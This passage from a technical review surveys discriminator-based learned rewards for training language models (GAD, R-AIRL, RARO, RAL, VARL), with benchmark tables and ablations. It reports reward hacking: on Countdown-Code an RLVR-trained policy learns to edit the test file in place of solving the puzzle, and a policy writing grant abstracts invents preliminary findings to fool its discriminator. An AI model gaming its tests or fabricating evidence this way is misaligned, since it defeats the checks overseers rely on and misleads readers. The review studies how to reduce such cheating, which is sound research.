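*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes no special precautions. Its method, GAD, imitates GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model. Ordinary on-policy distillation is ruled out because GPT-5-Chat returns only text. GAD's discriminator gives each whole response a single score. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's response above the policy's, and the policy trains with GRPO, using the score as its reward.

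After training with 200,000 prompts from public chat logs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received a GPT-4o score of 49.2 with SFT and 50.8 with GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, SFT either lowered the starting model's score or barely raised it, while GAD still improved it. In Chi and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators preferred GAD's responses more than half of the time in almost every comparison. The gains in score are small, and for each experiment the team reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with responses of acceptable length. GAD is also a chat method, so these results don't show whether a discriminator can teach reasoning.

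In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) apply the discriminator to the reasoning itself, so their method, R-AIRL, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. To stop the discriminator from relying on style, they include text from both the expert and the policy in the good examples and in the bad ones. The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any policy reasoning that ends in the expert's answer. The bad examples are policy reasoning that ends in a different answer and expert reasoning to which they added errors.

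This sorting weakens the claim that R-AIRL needs no verifier, because it compares the policy's final answer with the expert's, as RLVR does to check mathematics. R-AIRL feeds the result to a discriminator, whereas RLVR uses it as the reward.

Unlike a checker, the learned reward scores single tokens, so Fanconi and colleagues could use it to find the first faulty step in a solution, with up to 86% accuracy. Using it to pick the best of 16 responses raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. Training with it beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, when the team chose the best of three versions for each. On GSM8K's word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% after SFT and 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution. Scoring every token made the reward harder to optimize, and accuracy fell to 38.4%.

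In RARO, the method described earlier, Cai and colleagues show the discriminator only final answers, so the demonstrations don't need to include reasoning. The discriminator compares a demonstration's answer with the policy's, reasons before giving its verdict, and can declare a tie. Bou and colleagues simplified this in RAL. Their discriminator reads a prompt and one answer, then outputs a single token, A for a demonstration or B for the policy's answer. The policy's only reward is the probability of A.

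A discriminator that has only a single token for judging a multiplication can still improve in stages. For example, the product of 4321 and 8765 must end in 5, so the discriminator can learn to reject an answer that ends in 4. Once the policy gets the last digit right, that test no longer distinguishes its answers from the demonstrations, and the discriminator has to find another. Bou and colleagues describe this as a curriculum. As evidence, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but it still tended to score the policy's answers higher when they were closer to the true product.

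*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verifier and adds a discriminator to reward what the verifier misses. Its method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards, so a response earns the discriminator's score only if it passes the verifier. The discriminator receives only selected features of each response. For bug fixes, the method removes the reasoning. For stories, a language model writes a short description of plot, style and tone. When the discriminator received full stories, it relied on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short.

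### Keeping the policy and discriminator in balance

The three-response example shows why the discriminator has to keep training. At the start, an ideal discriminator gives C a 0.73 probability of being a demonstration. If the discriminator never changes, a policy that always writes C earns 0.73, even though the demonstrator writes C only 53% of the time. Once the discriminator refits to this policy, C earns $0.53/(0.53+1)$, or 0.35. A policy that matches the demonstrator earns 0.5, and Damani and colleagues show that no policy can earn more against an ideal, up-to-date discriminator.

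Two experiments support updating the discriminator throughout training. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With continued updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Bou and colleagues asked a policy for research abstracts without naming a field and rewarded it when Claude Haiku 4.5, a fixed judge, mistook its abstract for a real biomedical one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept learning from real abstracts, almost all the output became biomedical and stayed varied.

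A discriminator that keeps learning can still become too strong or too weak, as SeqGAN's did. The recent methods use several of the same remedies.

Most of these methods pretrain the discriminator. Chi and colleagues use one pass through the data to train the policy with SFT and to pretrain the discriminator. When they skipped the discriminator's pretraining, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.0, slightly below plain SFT. Fanconi and colleagues pretrain the discriminator for 250 steps, and Damani and colleagues for 20.

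Two of the methods also pause the discriminator's training when it becomes too accurate. Damani and colleagues skip an update when the discriminator classifies more than 80% of the latest examples correctly. Bou and colleagues set the limit at 75% for most tasks and 90% for multiplication, and they allow at most 50 skips in a row (20 for multiplication).

A discriminator trained only on the newest responses can also stop penalising old tricks, which lets the policy return to them. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues draw half of the discriminator's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without this store, the discriminator's reward swung wildly after about 300 steps, and it ended up predicting a tie every time. Damani and colleagues also store old responses, as do Bou and colleagues in their hardest experiment, where they also score responses with a second copy of the discriminator.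 This copy moves only 0.5% of the way towards the trained one at each update, so the reward changes smoothly.

The tie option deals with a problem at the end of training. When the two answers are equally good, a discriminator forced to choose can only guess, so the policy's reward is randomly 0 or 1. On mathematics, Cai and colleagues reward the discriminator with 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so its best choice is a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy always gets 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 steps, the discriminator was choosing a tie about 70% of the time.

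They measured what each component contributes by removing it and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and discriminator | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Discriminator sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Discriminator gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
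| No store of old answers | 35.4% |
| SFT | 35.7% |

The margin of error is about two points, so the first two or three rows are hard to tell apart. The last changes eliminate the method's whole advantage over SFT. Bou and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a discriminator that sees one answer and doesn't reason, possibly because they trained it as an ordinary classifier and used its probability as the reward. Cai and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on its verdicts, which are a noisier signal.

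The form of the reward also matters when there is a checker. A common choice in adversarial imitation is $\log(D/(1-D))$, where $D$ is the probability that the response is a demonstration. If a correct bug fix has $D=0.2$, this reward is −1.39, while a wrong fix fails the check and earns 0, so the policy would learn to write wrong fixes. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which is always between 0 and 1.

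### How close to a checker?

Cai et al. and Bou et al. tested their methods on tasks that have a checker, but they never trained the policy on the checker's results. This let them compare a learned reward with both SFT and RLVR.

| Task | Policy size | SFT | Same-size discriminator | Larger discriminator | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (Cai and colleagues) | 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | | 57.7 |
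| DeepMath (Cai and colleagues) | 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | | 66.2 |
| Multiplication (Bou and colleagues) | 0.6B | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code (Bou and colleagues) | 1.7B | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas (Bou and colleagues) | 8B | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

The figures are percentages correct, except those for Countdown-Code, where the policy writes its solution to a number puzzle into a small program. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards out of 100, and a well-formed but wrong submission earns 20. If every submission was well formed, rewards of 87.8 and 85.8 correspond to about 85% and 82% correct, and the SFT model's 44.9 corresponds to about 31%.

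On Countdown, the learned reward beat the best baseline without a checker by 13.7 points and trailed RLVR by 3.3. On DeepMath, it beat the best such baseline by 8.2 points and trailed RLVR by 8.7. SFT on the final answers slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 44.2% before training to 42.3%. Repeated rounds of DPO, with the expert's answer as the preferred response, left it at 36.9%.

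If, as Swamy and colleagues argue, a learned reward helps when judging is easier than writing, the gap to RLVR should be smaller on Countdown than on DeepMath. Anyone can check a Countdown solution with a few sums, but checking a mathematics answer often means solving the problem. With 1.5-billion-parameter models on both tasks, the gap was 3.3 points on Countdown and 9.6 on DeepMath.

The discriminator on DeepMath also had help that a discriminator for essays would lack, because it saw the expert's answer and that answer was correct. Suppose it declares a tie whenever the final answers agree, and identifies the expert 70% of the time when they differ. The policy then earns 0.6 for a correct answer and 0.3 on average for a wrong one. So a discriminator that can compare final answers and identify the expert modestly well gives a usable approximation of the checker's verdict.

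In experiments by Bou and colleagues, a larger discriminator closed the gap to RLVR. On Countdown-Code, results with the smaller discriminators stopped improving or got worse, results with the 14-billion-parameter one approached those of the checker-based runs, and results with the 32-billion-parameter one overtook them after 4,000 steps. That lead is within the margin of error, and the run with the largest discriminator was longer than the checker-based runs, so "matched" is safer than "beat".

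The clearest win over RLVR is on chemical formulas, where the policy reads a molecule written as a line of symbols and counts its atoms. RLVR learns only when responses to the same prompt get different rewards. If the policy is right 2% of the time and writes eight responses, all eight fail 85% of the time, and RLVR learns nothing from them. The discriminator can still score a formula that is one hydrogen atom off higher than one that is ten off. But SFT scored 94.5%, far above both reinforcement learning methods, probably because the task takes little reasoning. A developer would have no reason to use either method there.

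The learned reward is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath problem 16 times, then used the discriminator to choose between answers in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Training with the learned reward took less extra time than you would expect from the number of generated texts. Each step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, though the learned reward also needed more steps.

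### When the checker misses something

Tests on a bug fix don't show whether the programmer's code is still recognizable. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each paired with a person's correction. RLVR and VARL both raised the share of programs fixed, VARL from 50% to 65%. The RLVR model did this by rewriting the programs, even though it was prompted not to, while the VARL model made small edits like the human ones. SFT also produced small edits, but they often didn't work.

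The pattern was similar for short stories, where the "checker" was a language model that compared each story with one from Reddit. VARL raised the win rate against the human stories from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5. RLVR did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

Damani and colleagues used Countdown-Code for its original purpose, testing whether models cheat. The policy can edit the file that tests its solution, so the checker is flawed by design. The policy trained with RLVR soon learned to change the test instead of solving the puzzle. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time, although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

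This can work because the discriminator gives lower scores to behavior that is more common in the policy's submissions than in the demonstrations. If half of the policy's passing submissions cheat and 10% of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating submission a score of $0.1/0.6$, or 0.17, and an honest one $0.9/1.4$, or 0.64. During training, cheating rose at around step 30 and then fell back. A drift penalty didn't have the same effect. Even with a stronger penalty, RLVR after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time, perhaps because a cheating submission shares most of its tokens with an honest one.

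### Why did the discriminator fail alone in one study and succeed in another?

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score without the checker. These policies made small edits, as people do, and rarely cheated, but their accuracy hardly improved on either bug fixing or Countdown-Code. The team concluded that a discriminator learns style more easily than correctness, because the size of an edit is visible but its correctness isn't. Yet Bou and colleagues matched the checker with a discriminator alone on a version of Countdown-Code.

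The two studies differ most in length of training. Damani and colleagues went through their 15,000 puzzles once, in about 117 steps of 128 puzzles, and the first 20 steps trained only the discriminator. Bou and colleagues used the same learning rate for the policy but ran up to 10,000 steps of 64 puzzles, or more than 40 passes through a dataset of the same size. Their largest discriminator needed about 17 passes to overtake the checker-based runs. If a discriminator learns surface features first and correctness later, a single pass may end before it starts to learn correctness.

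The discriminator's size also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. VARL's discriminator is a copy of the policy, with 3 billion parameters on this task. A discriminator of the same size in RAL reached an average reward of 71.8, well below the checker but far above SFT. Cai and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary Countdown from 2.0% to 54.4% with a discriminator that shared the model's network.

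Bou and colleagues also gave their discriminator more help. Its prompt states the puzzle's rules, including that a valid solution uses each number exactly once and reaches the target. The discriminator receives the policy's arithmetic expression on its own, with a note on whether the policy changed the test file. In the multiplication task, the prompt calls the demonstrations "exact-product" answers. A language model that can already do some arithmetic can follow these instructions from the first step, so part of the reward came from the prompt rather than the demonstrations.

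The demonstrations were also cleaner. GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions, and an automated checker kept only those that passed every check, whereas one in ten demonstrations in the other study involved cheating. The checker never scored the policy's own responses during training, but it filtered the demonstrations the policy learned to imitate. In a field without a checker, experts would need to do that filtering.

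Finally, Bou and colleagues started from Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on, while Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, which wasn't built to reason. A reward on answers can make good reasoning more common only if the model already produces some. Discriminator size and training length are the only conditions anyone has varied separately, so the relative importance of the prompt, the clean data and the starting model is unknown.

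### Does it work where nobody can check?

For the first real test, poetry writing, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 then judged whether the policy's poem or the published one was better. The 7-billion-parameter policy won 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT, the best baseline at that size. The policy still usually lost to the published poem, and a language model's judgments of poetry are not strong evidence of quality.

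Bou and colleagues chose a more practical task, writing the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator 235 billion, and the demonstrations were about 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators saw a real abstract next to a generated one and had to pick the generated one. Biomedical scientists, some of them still doctoral students, picked wrongly 55% of the time, no better than chance. Abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol fooled them 37% of the time, and those by Claude Opus 5 fooled them 27% of the time. However, before this training, the policy had already fooled them 44% of the time, and the margins of error are about nine points.

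Five language models were harder to fool. The trained policy fooled them 35% of the time on average, and no alternative did so more than 4% of the time. One alternative was SFT on the same abstracts, but Bou and colleagues sampled the SFT model only at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature closed the gap between likelihood training and language GANs in 2018, so this comparison lacks its most important control, the SFT model sampled at a lower temperature.

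An output can also fool an evaluator without being good. As training went on, the generated abstracts increasingly based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, which the policy had to invent because it was given only a title. Real abstracts mention preliminary data, and a discriminator that can't check whether the data exist will reward convincing inventions. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the discriminator real results, which would at least let the discriminator check the abstract against them.

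The discriminator's size is another obstacle for a large laboratory. The strongest results came from discriminators several times larger than the policy, up to about 19 times on Countdown-Code. A developer that has such a model could often distil it into the policy instead. When the policy is already the developer's largest model, no larger discriminator is available. With a discriminator the same size as the policy, the learned reward beat RLVR on chemical formulas but did worse on the other four tasks.
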